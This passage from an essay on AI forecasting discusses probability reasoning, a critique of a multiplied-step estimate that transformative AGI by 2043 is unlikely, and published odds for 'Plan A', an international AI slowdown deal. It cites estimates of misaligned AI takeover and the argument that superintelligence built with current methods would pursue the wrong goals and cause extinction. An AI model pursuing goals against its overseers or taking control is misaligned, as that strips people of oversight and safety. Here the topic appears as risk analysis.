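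Readers can also use the lower bound to find estimates that contradict each other. If two preconditions each have an 80 percent chance of holding, there is at least a 60 percent chance that both hold, so they can't be incompatible. The chances of two incompatible preconditions can't add up to more than 100 percent. For example, someone who accepts the conflict in the table and thinks covert projects have a 70 percent chance of staying far behind can give at most a 30 percent chance that people will own near-frontier AI.

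If each of the nine preconditions has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all nine hold is between 0 and 80 percent, and it is 13 percent if they are independent. To narrow that range, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each precondition is if the earlier ones hold. For two preconditions A and B, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

People often break the upper bound without noticing, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave the higher estimate, although every future with both events includes a suspension. The invasion supplied a cause and made the suspension easier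 to imagine. Similarly, a deal between the United States and China may seem more likely in a story where a frightening accident leads to it than on its own.

### The danger of multiplying many steps

The opposite mistake is to divide an outcome into many steps, estimate the probability of each as if it were independent of the others, and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) knew about this danger when they wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4 percent chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043.

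They conceded that such a method is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had used it fairly. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they thought a world close to such AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world, and would also be more likely to go to war. They also tried to define the steps broadly enough to include other routes to the same result.

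The deadline is still 16 years away, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but some of its steps have moved a long way.

| Step | Estimate in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AI that can do nearly all valuable work | 60% | Great progress, not complete |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | Progress mainly where software can check the answers |
| AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% | True of some tasks |
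| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not yet |
| Enormous growth in chips and power | 46% | Under way |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | None so far |

According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The odds for the cost step, which are the lowest of any step, also look too pessimistic for some kinds of office work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of AI research skill, an average AI run cost about 3 percent as much as a human expert's attempt. Physical work is different because the robots it needs are still missing.

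The method is sensitive to its inputs. Suppose someone raised the estimates for algorithms, learning, cost and chips to 95, 80, 60 and 80 percent, figures invented here for illustration. The total would rise 20-fold, from 0.4 to about 8 percent, with the other six estimates unchanged. The four steps also tend to succeed together, because better AI attracts money for chips, and more chips help researchers improve AI. A forecaster who underestimates this connection at every step will end up with a total that is much too low.

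The forecast is also less relevant to whether a slowdown is needed than its title suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't count superhuman AI that is too expensive for ordinary work, or AI without good robots, but either could still do AI research and start an intelligence explosion.

### How likely is Plan A?

The published odds for Plan A come from different people and dates, and they don't all measure the same thing.

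| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 July | 5–20% that Plan A or something like it happens, and about a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does | Rodriguez and Cox |
| 3 August | Plan A up from 15% to 18%, and Plan D, the race, down from 30% to 20% | Lawfare |
| 29 October | 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for Plan D, the range across five of the authors | Hamamoto |

The range in July was the authors' own, while the 15 percent chance of catastrophe was a figure Kokotajlo cited. That 15 percent already assumes that Plan A happens, so the chance that the plan both happens and avoids catastrophe is 0.85 times 5 to 20 percent, or about 4 to 17 percent.

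The August figures came from the interviewer, who said Kokotajlo had revised his odds after the Hugging Face incident. Hamamoto last checked the authors' supplement in October, so its estimates may be older than that. They may be lower than July's because they leave out other plans that are "something like" Plan A.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, is less optimistic than Kokotajlo about what would follow. In the supplement that Hamamoto describes, Lifland estimates that if governments attempt Plan A from early 2029, it has a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future. An attempt might fail before the plan is fully in place, which could explain part of the difference.

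The authors' forecasts have since moved earlier. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that, on the current path, an AI able to match the work of an AI company's researchers would arrive sometime in 2027 (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). In August, Kokotajlo still thought AI research would probably not be fully automated until after 2027. If the newer forecast is right, a deal in 2029 would probably come too late. Governments could make a similar deal earlier, but they would have much less time to prepare.

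### What low odds say about a plan

A plan can have low odds because people probably won't try it or because it would probably fail if they did. Only a high chance of failure is a direct argument against recommending it. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 25 percent if companies race and 72 percent under Plan A. On his figures, moving one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by almost half a point, even if Plan A remained unlikely.

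Advocates deciding where to put their effort still need to consider how likely a plan is to be tried. Lifland also considers a plan in which America slows its own companies through domestic regulation, and gives it a 45 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. That is 20 points better than the race, compared with 47 points better for Plan A. So if the same effort would raise the chance of domestic regulation at least two and a half times as much as the chance of Plan A, advocates should start with regulation. This fits Kokotajlo's later view that America should act at home first.

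Marius Hobbhahn and his colleagues wrote their 2022 success stories to find out which factors would make a good outcome more likely. Even an unlikely story can help with this, because the same factor may help in several stories. For example, better methods for inspecting data centres would be useful in Plan A, in an indefinite halt and in a more limited treaty.

Mowshowitz's reason is that political odds can change quickly, as they did with the Covid lockdowns. The revision after the Hugging Face incident was small, but it followed a single event in which nobody died. People may also find it easier to act after a shock if someone has already worked out a plan.

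The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with the best existing alternatives, not with a pleasant future in which nobody has to make hard choices. This is reasonable, because a detailed plan can look worse than a vague one simply by stating its requirements. In the project's list of further work, Larsen argues that plans nobody has worked through in detail are more likely to contain hidden contradictions. But a comparison with weak alternatives can't show that Plan A is good enough to succeed.

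Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think most hopeful stories assume that alignment is unrealistically easy. They co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and the expected outcome is human extinction. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, all things considered, he doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time, though he thinks they probably could if they carried out Plan A really well.

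This disagreement matters so much because a story can't be more likely than any of its preconditions. If alignment work has only a 2 percent chance of being finished in time, a story that depends on it has at most a 2 percent chance of coming true, however well governments cooperate. Nobody can reliably measure that chance. *The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable but also said he actually thinks the risk is above 50 percent.

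Yudkowsky and Soares think a policy response could still prevent catastrophe if it were strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence with current methods. Alignment research wouldn't have to succeed by a particular date under a halt, but governments would have to recognise the danger in time, then verify that everyone has stopped and find covert projects, possibly for much longer than under Plan A.
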